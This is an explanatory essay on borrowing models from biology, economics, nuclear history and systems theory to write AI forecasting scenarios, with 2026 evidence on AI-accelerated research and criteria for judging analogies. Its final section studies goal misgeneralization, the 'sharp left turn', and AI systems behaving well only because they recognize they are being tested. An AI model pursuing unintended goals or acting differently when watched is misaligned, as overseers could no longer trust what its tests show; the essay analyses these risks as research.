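Ludwig von Bertalanffy, the Austrian biologist who founded general systems theory, made the classic argument for borrowing. In *General System Theory* (1968), he claimed that some laws apply to any system with a certain structure, whatever its parts are made of. For example, a lump of radioactive material and a colony of bacteria treated with disinfectant can both shrink exponentially. This happens whenever each atom or bacterium has about the same chance of disappearing in the next minute.

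Bertalanffy used *analogy* to mean a superficial similarity between things that share neither causes nor laws, such as the growth of a crystal and the growth of an animal. He thought analogies scientifically worthless. He used *homology* for cases where the causes differ but the laws have the same form. Heat isn't a fluid, for instance, but its flow obeys the same kind of equation. Even a homology provides only the form of the law. Bacterial deaths and uranium decay can both follow an exponential curve, but the half-life of uranium can't be calculated from the death rate of bacteria. A writer who borrows an exponential curve still has to measure its rate in the new field.

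Most analogies for AI don't come with a general law. Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like…* (2023) reviews dozens of metaphors used in policy debates, including AI as a brain, a tool, an alien mind, electricity, oil and a nuclear weapon. Maas argues that the choice of metaphor influences which policies seem natural. For example, a ministry that thinks of AI as electricity will plan for cheap access and technical standards, while one that thinks of it as a nuclear weapon will plan for secrecy and inspections. Scenario writers have used a few of these analogies to work out dates, growth rates or the behavior of governments.

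### Growth that levels off

The logistic equation started as a model of population growth:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

In the logistic model, N is the population, r is its growth rate when resources are plentiful, and K is the largest population the environment can support. Growth is nearly exponential at first and slows to a stop as N approaches K, which produces an S-shaped curve. Researchers who study the spread of technology let N stand for the people who already use a product and K for everyone who eventually will. New users hear about the product from existing ones, much as people catch a disease from each other, until few are left to persuade, so the mechanism is roughly the same in both fields. In a scenario, the model adds a delay between when a capable system exists and when most firms use it.

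Writers also apply the S-curve to AI capability itself, though how it fits there is much less clear. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company's Claude models speed up its own work, includes a stall among three possible futures. As the news site The Decoder reports, the exponential curves might turn out to be S-curves, or energy and chips might run short. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because no flattening is visible yet. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a logistic curve at a tenth of its ceiling still has 90 percent of its initial relative growth rate, and noisy data would hardly show the difference. The lack of flattening suggests that the ceiling isn't close, but growth would look much the same whether the ceiling were ten times the current level or didn't exist.

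Nobody knows what the ceiling K would be for AI capability as a whole, but test scores cannot exceed 100 percent. On CORE-Bench, which tests the ability to reproduce published research, models went from about 20 percent in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later. The flattening at the end reflects the test's maximum score rather than a limit on AI.

### The brain as a yardstick for computing

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model of when AGI might arrive borrows from neuroscience and evolutionary biology. It uses the brain's computation per second to estimate what an AI system needs while it runs. It estimates the computation needed for training from a human lifetime of learning or, in a far more demanding version, from the whole of evolution. Cotra combined several such "biological anchors" with trends in computing prices, spending and algorithms. The model let scenario writers turn an open question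 about intelligence into a date they could calculate. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of how fast AI could take off built on the same approach.

The simplest version assumes that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common but very uncertain estimate. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so learning up to age thirty takes 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations. If the brain performs a hundred times more operations a second, the total is 10²⁶.

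Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, objected in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021) that brains and computers use resources so differently that we can infer very little about one's total use from the other's. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, and nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. The computation AGI requires also depends on algorithms that people haven't discovered yet and that may not resemble anything in biology. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the foundation where Cotra worked, replied that the model was meant to bound the date, not pinpoint it.

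Yudkowsky's objection holds against anyone who treats an estimate of the brain's computation as the amount AGI requires. By 2023, developers had trained models with more than 10²⁴ operations, but AGI had not arrived by early 2026. A defender of the lifetime anchor could answer that the brain performs more than 10¹⁵ operations a second, or that machines learn less efficiently than children. Both answers are reasonable, but with that much room for adjustment, the anchor can be made to fit almost any date. Cotra's model is still useful for showing which assumptions a date depends on.

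### Past jumps in economic growth

In papers from 2000 and 2008, the economist Robin Hanson described economic history as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, under foraging, then farming, then industry, each with a much higher growth rate than the last. In his model, the next transition is the arrival of machines that can replace human labor, and the earlier jumps in growth rate give a rough idea of how large the next would be. The world economy currently doubles in about 20 years. If growth became a hundred times faster, roughly the scale of the earlier jumps by Hanson's estimates, it would double in less than three months.

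Scenario writers can learn from Hanson's model that a growth rate can change suddenly after staying steady for centuries. But the model is based on two transitions, and estimates of ancient output are poor. Repeating the ratio also doesn't explain why machines would produce another jump. Economists have since worked on an explanation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) traces this work to a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion and colleagues on the conditions under which automation makes growth accelerate. It also cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. So a jump in the wider economy had not visibly begun, but this barely tests a model in which change comes abruptly.

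### Nuclear weapons and rivalry over AI

Scenarios about governments take most of their language from nuclear history. The American and Chinese governments replace the Cold War powers, advanced chips replace enriched uranium, and data center inspections replace reactor inspections. CFG's Arms Race and Diplomacy scenarios follow this pattern, with a race in one and an agreement in the other. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, goes further by modelling "mutual assured AI malfunction" on nuclear deterrence, with each state holding back from a bid for dominance because its rivals would sabotage the project.

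One mechanism from the nuclear arms race can also arise with AI, because it depends only on incentives and secrecy. A government that can't see what its rival is building has reason to build more itself, and its rival then has the same reason. Arms control is harder to borrow. Inspectors can count missiles, but a copy of an AI model fits on a few storage drives, and private companies develop the models and sell them to the public for ordinary uses. Deterrence also requires each side to know roughly what the other has, and if a laboratory automated its research in secret, its rivals wouldn't know to respond until late. Finally, an AI model can help design its successor, which a warhead can't do, so scenario writers have to get that part of the story from models of feedback.

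### Feedback

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would then unquestionably follow. People now call this process recursive self-improvement. In a July 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill list some who apply the term to any feedback from AI to its own improvement and others who reserve it for faster-than-exponential growth or full autonomy.

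A short equation shows when Good's conclusion follows:

dA/dt = cAᵖ

A is the level of the technology, c is a constant, and p measures the strength of the feedback. If A rises by 1 percent, new improvements arrive p percent faster. Each doubling of A then takes 2¹⁻ᵖ times as long as the one before:

| p | Successive doublings, if the first takes 12 months | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24 and 34 months | Growth continues but slows relative to the size of A |
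| 1 | 12, 12, 12 and 12 months | Exponential growth |
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months | A reaches infinity after 41 months |

No real quantity becomes infinite, so in the last case some factor outside the equation has to slow the growth before month 41. A writer can't work out from the equation what that factor will be.

Cunningham and colleagues apply this to algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computation to train an equally capable model. They split p into two parts. The first is the effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones, which can be weak because people find the easy ideas first. The second is the effect of better algorithms on AI models, which become more capable and speed up research. In an invented example, the first part is 0.3, a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.5 percent, and a 1 percent gain in capability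 speeds up discovery by 0.8 percent. Then p = 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7, and growth slows even though AI contributes to every discovery. If a 1 percent gain in capability sped up discovery by 1.6 percent instead, p would be 1.1 and growth would accelerate by itself.

Good's "unquestionably" was therefore too strong, because machines could do all the research and still run out of easy ideas faster than they improved. Studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors put the first part of p well below 1. Yet progress can also speed up when p is below 1, as long as people keep adding researchers and chips. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) similarly points out that each further improvement can take more work while the calendar time between improvements shrinks. Seeing progress accelerate is not enough to conclude that it would continue without more inputs.

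### Bottlenecks

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to calculate how much a faster component speeds up a whole process. If AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor s, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and AI does 90 hours of that work 20 times faster. Those 90 hours shrink to 4.5 and the other 10 are unchanged, so the project takes 14.5 hours, which is 6.9 times faster. Even if the 90 hours shrank to nothing, the project would still take 10 hours, so the speed-up can never exceed 10 times. Automating 99 percent of the work would raise that limit to 100 times, which is why the last few tasks matter so much in a scenario about automated research.

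The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this happened at Anthropic, where human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of the company's code. But f can change, because a laboratory can also hand over part of the reviewing to AI or choose projects that need less of it. Estimating f requires a list of the tasks involved. Epoch AI, a research organization, has drafted a list of more than sixty, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

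Cunningham and colleagues discuss possible shortages of human labor, data and several uses of computing power. In one deliberately extreme example, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the level of algorithms and T is training computation. Better algorithms therefore help only while there is enough computation to exploit them. With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. They also expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of training that are easy to check and then stalls on the rest. For example, if software uses a chip at 50 percent of its potential, research can at most double that percentage.

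### Stocks, flows and delays

Donella Meadows, a systems scientist, popularized another set of rules in *Thinking in Systems* (2008). A *stock* is an accumulated amount, like water in a bathtub, and *flows* raise or lower it. Stocks usually change slowly even when flows change suddenly. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. Such cancellations reduce the number of chips that would have started running a few years later, but they don't shrink the stock already running, so a scenario that shows an immediate slowdown has the timing wrong.

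Delays also make people overreact. Suppose a data center takes two years to build. Companies order more capacity during a shortage, keep ordering because nothing has opened yet, and then get all of it at once.

In a hypothetical example, safety evaluators can examine four major models a year. They keep up while laboratories produce three. If automated research raises that number to six, the backlog grows by two models a year, even though the evaluators' budget and standards haven't changed.

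The financial feedback loop is slow for similar reasons. Better AI earns revenue that pays for chips to train still better AI, but contracts and construction take time. Cunningham and colleagues leave this loop out of their main calculation partly because it is slow.

### Evidence from 2026

Until recently, writers had to guess the values in these equations. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work involved at least close collaboration with Claude, but Claude did none of it fully autonomously.

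Anthropic based the index on about 15,000 tasks drawn from its records for July, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic's own model, Claude, studied how people carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated them. The index measures how much work is delegated to Claude, not how much faster the work gets done. If the 26 percent were a share of working time and Claude finished it instantly, Amdahl's law would give an overall speed-up of only 1.35 times. Any larger effect would have to come from the work that people and Claude do together.

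Anthropic has a separate threshold for speed, which it meets when AI lets it make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic did not believe its models had met it as of its August risk report. Newer evidence casts doubt on that assessment. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. In results published in November, it found that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Rodriguez gives METR's range for the speed-up in capabilities more broadly as 1.3 to 3.

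METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI but called that figure uncertain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

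Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions because the details could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to tell by how much. The measurements also cover only one company and mostly well-specified tasks.

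A doubled pace doesn't establish that p is above 1, because Anthropic's computing power was also growing over the same period. Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the feedback directly, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculated that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra index point made research at least 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's engineers had reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, over a period in which its models improved by 16 points. Since 4^(1/16) is about 1.09, the reported gain works out to 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold, and the engineers probably overestimated it.

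The gap between 9 and 15 percent is sensitive to the assumptions behind the threshold. The 15 percent figure assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of a tenfold annual gain, which by itself would lower the threshold to about 7 percent and reverse the conclusion. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing going to internal coding agents rose 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing much faster than assumed, each unit of input is producing less, which would raise the threshold. The July note calls the calibration "very loose", which seems right.

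Later reports from staff suggest stronger feedback. Employees using Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If the two models were four index points apart, the gain would have grown by 19 percent per point. But these numbers come from informal polls and interviews, and programmers have badly misjudged such gains before. They also describe people's own work, not the whole research process. Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that progress also depends on chips and data, so research has to speed up by much more than a factor of two to double the overall pace. By Amdahl's formula, speeding up about half the process 12-fold would be enough to produce METR's figure of 1.9.

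AI systems working alone do much worse. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. Their best attempts achieved 15 percent of that technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. In a METR test reported by The Decoder, six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 to speed up the training of a small language model, but they made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that helps with the apple harvest but can pick only the low-hanging fruit.

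These results are consistent with human judgment being a bottleneck, so that AI makes researchers faster but doesn't replace them. However, METR found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck that would slow progress over the next year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The British government's AI Security Institute is more cautious. Its *Technical primer*, published at the end of November, notes that progress could slow as well as speed up.

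Cotra's extrapolation is conditional, which matters a great deal to a scenario writer. If the pace stays at 1.9 times the old rate, two years bring 3.8 years of progress by the old standard. If the pace rises by another factor of 1.9 in the second year, they bring 5.5. Both versions give the same total after the first year, and METR has been able to observe only about that first year.

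## Checking whether a likeness between domains is real

A *spurious correspondence* is a likeness between two domains that doesn't rest on a shared mechanism and so supports no prediction. Writers have trouble spotting these in their own work, because they usually pick a borrowed model for its fit with what is already known. Philosophers and psychologists have studied what makes an analogy useful, and scenario writers can turn the resulting criteria into a checking procedure.

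### What makes an analogy good

An analogy uses a familiar field, called the source domain, to learn about another, called the target domain. The psychologist Dedre Gentner argued in *Structure-Mapping* (1983) that an analogy carries over relations between things rather than their attributes. When people compare an atom to the solar system, they carry over the idea that a heavy center attracts lighter bodies, which therefore move around it, and ignore the fact that the sun is hot and yellow. Gentner also argued that people favor relations that belong to a connected system, a property she called *systematicity*. In this example, the attraction explains the movement, so the two relations carry over together.

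People don't reliably recall analogies of this kind. According to Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), people are mostly reminded of past situations by surface similarities, such as similar characters and settings, although this seems less true of experts. A large, secretive AI laboratory may remind a writer of the Manhattan Project because both involve brilliant scientists and a lot of money. Those features could matter, but the writer still has to show how.

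Two domains can share a logical structure without justifying conclusions about one from the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same color as" among swans follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as" among line segments. Swans of the same color often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that line segments of the same length do too.

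Some similarities count against the conclusion an analogy is meant to support. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps they could live on Mars. Mars today is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was, but the ancient planet was probably more hospitable, because cold hinders life.

The economist John Maynard Keynes introduced terms for sorting the features of an analogy. The *positive analogy* consists of the known similarities and the *negative analogy* of the known differences. The *neutral analogy* consists of features of the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target, and any prediction has to come from these features. For nuclear weapons and AI, the positive analogy includes rival governments that can't see each other's programs. The negative analogy includes how easily people can copy an AI model. The neutral analogy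 includes whether a frightening near-disaster would lead governments to negotiate, as the Cuban missile crisis helped to do.

The philosopher Mary Hesse added two conditions in 1966. The known similarities must be causally related to the feature that the analogy predicts, and the target must not be known to lack an essential property of the source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes both conditions as sensible but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory, including its color and its ability to melt metal. He predicted that lightning would also share a thirteenth, an attraction to pointed metal rods. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the thirteenth, so he proposed an experiment. Which properties are essential also depends on what the analogy is used for. Hesse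 thought the analogy between heat and a fluid became unacceptable once physicists found that heat isn't conserved, but an engineer can still use the equation the two share to calculate how fast a wall loses heat.

Paul Bartha's 2010 account is the most useful for scenario writers. He requires a clear connection in the source between the known similarities and the predicted feature, and some reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target. For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, so perhaps the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. To test this, Bartha would list everything the proof about rectangles uses and check whether any of it is missing in three dimensions. Counting other similarities between boxes and rectangles would not help. Likewise, a model borrowed from another domain can fail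 because one condition is missing, even if the two domains are alike in twenty other ways.

Passing Bartha's test makes a conclusion plausible enough to investigate. A probability or a date requires measurements from the target domain.

### A procedure in six steps

A writer can apply these criteria as follows:

1. Write down each variable in the source and its counterpart in the target, and leave a gap where there isn't one.
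2. Name the mechanism that produces the behavior in the source, and explain why it would operate in the target.
3. List the known differences, and mark any that would stop the mechanism from working.
4. Measure the model's parameters in the target instead of carrying over their old values.
5. State a prediction about something the model was not fitted to.
6. Try rival models, and look for an observation on which they disagree.

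Suppose a writer wants to use an epidemic model for the spread of an AI agent among firms. This invented example starts with a map of the variables:

| Epidemic | Spread of an AI agent | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Infected person | Firm that uses the agent | Yes |
| Person who could catch the disease | Firm that could use the agent but doesn't yet | Mostly, although the number grows as the agent improves |
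| Contact between people | Managers compare notes, or employees change jobs | Partly, because advertising also reaches firms with no such contacts |
| Chance of infection per contact | Chance that a firm adopts after hearing from a user | Unknown until somebody measures it |
| Recovery with immunity | Cancelling the subscription | No, because a former customer can come back at any time |

The mechanism is that users persuade non-users. Persuasion might not matter at all for the agent, because a software company could add it to a product that most firms already own, and those firms would all get it on the same day without talking to anyone.

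The parameters matter just as much. Suppose each firm using the agent persuades an average of 0.3 new firms to adopt it each quarter, and 10 percent of users cancel each quarter. The number of users grows by 20 percent a quarter and doubles in just under a year. If a survey shows the true rate of persuasion is 0.15, growth falls to 5 percent a quarter and doubling takes about three and a half years. Halving one parameter makes the doubling time nearly four times as long, so a rate borrowed from an earlier product could badly mislead the writer.

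A rival model could assume that each firm decides alone and adopts the agent once its price falls below what it is worth to that firm. If the agent is worth a moderate amount to most firms, and very much or very little to a few, a steadily falling price also produces an S-shaped curve. Total adoption therefore can't show which model is right, but the order in which firms adopt might. In the epidemic model, firms with many ties to existing users adopt early, while in the price model those ties make no difference among firms that value the agent equally. A government that wants to speed up adoption needs to know which model is right, because demonstration projects would help more under the epidemic model and subsidies would help more under the price model.

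### Why a matching curve proves little

Take an exponential curve that starts at 1 and doubles every year, and a logistic curve with the same starting point and initial growth rate but a ceiling of 1,000. After t years, the exponential stands at 2ᵗ and the logistic at 1,000 / (1 + 999/2ᵗ):

| Year | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | about 970 |

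In year 5 the curves differ by 3 percent, which a small measurement error would hide. By year 10 one is twice as high as the other. A good fit to the first five years therefore barely helps in choosing between them.

Researchers in many fields made a similar mistake with *power laws*, in which the probability of an event of size x is proportional to x^(−α). Small events are common, but enormous ones happen far more often than a bell curve would allow. Taking logarithms gives

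ln p(x) = −α ln x + constant

which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. People who saw an approximately straight line on such a plot often concluded that they had found a power law.

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, checked 24 data sets for which somebody had conjectured a power law. They estimated the exponent α and the size above which the law might hold. Then they tested whether the data departed from it by more than chance would explain, and compared the fit with those of other distributions. They ruled out a power law for seven data sets, including the sizes of wildfires, the wealth of the richest Americans and the intensity of California earthquakes. The other 17 were consistent with a power law, but they found the case truly convincing only for the frequency of words in English text. City populations, deaths in wars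 and deaths in terrorist attacks fitted a power law, but other distributions were also plausible.

The method used to estimate a power law's exponent can greatly change the estimated risk of rare disasters. Clauset and colleagues generated artificial data with a true exponent α of 2.5. The traditional method, which fits a line to a histogram on logarithmic axes, gave estimates of 1.5 or less. If the smallest event has size 1, the probability of an event of at least size x is x^(1−α). For an event 1,000 times the smallest size, the true exponent gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000, while an estimate of 1.5 gives about 1 in 32. Using the traditional method to estimate the risk of a huge AI accident from a record of small ones could therefore overestimate it by a factor of a thousand.

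Better statistical methods help, but they can't supply data about events larger than any on record. Two distributions may be indistinguishable over the observed range and still give very different probabilities beyond it. Analysts also have to choose which part of the data to fit. *Power Laws Associated with Self-Organized Criticality* (2025) compares two studies that covered 11 of the same phenomena and should have found the same slopes. The slopes differed, apparently because the researchers chose their fitting ranges and applied the estimation method differently.

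### Fits that come from searching

A writer who tries enough analogies will find one that fits. Suppose someone tests 20 independent analogies, none of them sound, and each has a 5 percent chance of fitting the data by luck. The chance that at least one fits is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64 percent. Now suppose that one of the 20 is sound and is certain to fit. On average, 0.95 of the other 19 will fit too, so an analogy that passes is about as likely to be a lucky one as the sound one. Testing the survivors on new data removes most of the lucky ones and raises the odds in favor of the sound analogy to about 20 to 1. Real analogies are rarely independent, so these numbers are only a guide, but writers should keep a list of the analogies they rejected. Readers who see only the winner can't tell how impressed to be by its fit.

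The choice of which past cases to study can mislead people in the same way. Ecologists have looked for early-warning signals of sudden collapses, such as a lake turning murky or a fish population disappearing. In theory, a system close to a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its measurements should vary more (rising variance) and each should more closely resemble the one before it (rising autocorrelation). Researchers often tested these signals on historical records of systems that had collapsed.

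Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed why this is a poor test. They simulated animal populations that recover from small losses but die out if they fall below a threshold. Conditions never changed, so no population was drifting towards a tipping point, but 266 collapsed through runs of bad luck. Many of these showed strongly rising variance or autocorrelation just before they collapsed, because a run of bad luck moves a population steadily away from its usual size, which looks like the expected warning. These signals shouldn't count as successes even though the populations did collapse, because each population was still much more likely to recover at the moment of the supposed warning.

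The fallacy's name comes from court cases. In *People v. Collins*, a 1968 California case, a mathematics instructor testified that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description. The lower courts convicted a man who matched it. But if 24 million people could have committed the crime, about two innocent people would match, so a match alone couldn't prove guilt. The state's supreme court reversed the conviction.

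The same arithmetic applies to warning signals. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 systems collapse, and 40 of those show a signal beforehand. Of the 950 that survive, 190 also show it. Someone who studied only the 50 collapses would find that the signal preceded 80 percent of them. But a planner needs to know how many systems with the signal go on to collapse, which is only 40 of 230, or 17 percent.

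Later work found further problems. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show the signals without having any tipping point. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, built simple ecological models that collapse without showing the usual signals. The signals have also performed poorly on real data. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested them on lakes and found them of limited use. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports a similar failure for honey bees, based on a test of whether the signals separate colonies that collapse from colonies that survive.

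Some analysts also applied the tipping-point model to finance. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* found no sign of the slower recovery that the model predicts before a crash. Prices became more variable before every known crash, but also on seven occasions when no crash followed. Rising variability may still be a useful sign of risk in markets, but it doesn't show that crashes happen by the same mechanism as tipping points in lakes.

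People who study electricity, the internet and smartphones for early signs of a technological take-off risk the same mistake, because they have picked only technologies that took off. They also need to look at technologies that seemed promising at the same stage and then faded, such as supersonic passenger flight and 3D television.

### Forecasting from several analogies

Even a disciplined use of analogies may not improve forecasts, so it is worth testing. *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) tested one method by asking experts to predict what the parties in eight conflicts would decide. Each expert lists as many similar cases as possible, rates how similar each one is, and matches its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the new conflict. An administrator then derives the forecast from these answers.

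| How the experts forecast | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Unaided judgment | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 46% |
| Structured analogies, from experts with at least two analogies and direct experience of the closest one | 60% |

Unaided experts did little better than chance. Structured analogies helped, but more than half of those forecasts were still wrong. Experts who used the method, knew several relevant cases and had lived through one were right 60 percent of the time. That figure is harder to interpret, because such experts might have forecast better with any method. Working with other people made no difference to accuracy. Later tests of similar methods with less experienced forecasters have had mixed results.

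Experts' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, a press release about a related study by Green and Armstrong, reports that 28 percent of 68 high-confidence forecasts were right, compared with 41 percent of 35 low-confidence ones. It also reports that a form of role-play reduced error by 47 percent in earlier work.

An expert has less room to bend the evidence when an administrator turns the expert's similarity ratings into a forecast, provided the administrator's rule is fixed in advance. In an invented example, the question is whether governments will agree to inspect AI laboratories. The expert rates one past negotiation 7 out of 10 for similarity, and it ended in an agreement. She rates two others 5 and 4, and both ended without one. An administrator who follows the closest case will predict an agreement, while one who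 adds up the ratings will predict failure by 9 to 7. An administrator who could choose the rule after seeing the ratings could therefore choose the forecast, and the method would lose much of its value.

The group that performed best in the experiment had direct experience, and there may be no such group for automated AI research, which nobody has experienced in the way many diplomats have experienced arms control talks. Structured analogies are therefore better suited to questions about how governments, companies and voters will react than to questions about how fast the technology will improve.

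### Human evolution as a model for AI training

One of the most contested analogies in AI safety compares the training of AI systems with human evolution. Natural selection favored genes that left more copies of themselves, but people don't generally want to make as many copies of their genes as possible. They want things like food, sex and status, which used to lead to more surviving children, and many use contraception. By analogy, developers who train an AI system to score well on some objective might get a system that pursues a different goal that happened to produce high scores during training.

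Evan Hubinger and colleagues used evolution to illustrate this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), and Yudkowsky relied on it in *AGI Ruin* (2022). In 2022 Nate Soares, then Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the bolder prediction that an AI system's abilities would at some point start to work far outside the situations it was trained on, while its good behavior would not. He called this the "sharp left turn" and pointed to humans, whose abilities grew enormously without making them any more devoted to spreading their genes. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, replied in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023).

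The *mismatch claim* is that training a system on an objective needn't produce a system that pursues that objective. The *sharp-left-turn claim* is that this mismatch will emerge abruptly as the system's abilities grow. The evidence for the two claims is quite different.

Much of the dispute concerns the map of variables:

| Human evolution | Counterpart for supporters of the analogy | Counterpart for Pope |
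|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Training, which adjusts the numbers inside a model | Developers' search for better designs and training methods |
| Genes | The numbers inside the model | The design and the training method |
| Learning during a lifetime | What the model works out while people use it | Training |
| Move from ancestral to modern life | Move from training to use | New training on different data |

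Pope's comparison of training to learning in a brain fits the biology better. Genes build a brain that can learn and give it some built-in rewards, such as the taste of sugar, but an adult's knowledge and opinions develop through experience. Training acts directly on the network that will later make the decisions, as learning acts on a brain. On this view, people love ice cream because they grew up with it and learned to like it, not because they are ancestral humans behaving strangely in a new environment.

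But the mismatch claim still holds when the mapping between the domains changes, because its mechanism doesn't depend on genes. Any process that selects or rewards results will have trouble distinguishing between goals that produce the same results. Parents who reward a child for a tidy room may teach the child to tidy up, or to push everything under the bed. Nature also has many examples. Newly hatched sea turtles head for the brightest horizon, which used to lead them to the sea and now sometimes leads them to street lights.

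The sharp-left-turn claim relies on a single example, humans, and depends on why their abilities grew so quickly. Pope attributes that growth to culture. Most of what an animal learns dies with it, but once humans could teach their children much of what they knew, knowledge built up much faster than genes could change. AI training has no comparable obstacle to remove, because a model keeps what it learns and developers can copy it. Supporters can answer that automated AI research would cause a similar acceleration, with systems improving their successors faster than people can check those successors' goals. That is a serious possibility, but the argument for it depends on the feedback and bottlenecks in AI research, and human prehistory does little to support it.

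Other differences between natural selection and AI training give reasons for both reassurance and concern. Natural selection has no foresight, whereas developers can test a model, notice a problem and change the training. Our ancestors also couldn't want to spread their genes, because they didn't know genes existed, while a language model learns a great deal about human intentions from text. On the other hand, an AI system may behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested, which our ancestors could not do with natural selection.

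Experiments on AI systems are more informative than further comparisons with biology. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles well but often ran past the coin to the end. It had learned to reach the end of the level instead of the coin. The mismatch claim predicts this kind of failure, and the experiment could have turned out otherwise. Placing the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels made the agent much better at collecting it. These results do not show how often large language models acquire unintended goals, or how much varied training would help them.

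Dog breeding is a rival model. Breeders selected animals for their behavior and mostly got friendly dogs, so a writer who starts from dogs will probably be more optimistic than one who starts from humans. Choosing between the two by their conclusions repeats the search problem. A simpler rival, which leaves out biology, is that a system may learn any of several goals that fit its training data equally well. This explains the video game as well as evolution does, and it suggests measuring how many situations the training leaves out.

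A scenario writer can therefore include mismatched goals without relying on evolution. If the scenario includes a sharp left turn, it should state this as an assumption and give a mechanism in AI development that could cause it. The assumption is hard to test in advance because a system that will later turn and one that never will could both behave well until then, much as the exponential and logistic curves look the same in year 5. Developers can still check whether unwanted behavior becomes more common when a new model's abilities suddenly improve in areas its training didn't cover. If they find no such increase over several generations of models, the claim becomes less likely, though this evidence is weaker if a model can recognize tests.

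## Writing one detailed scenario with dates and numbers

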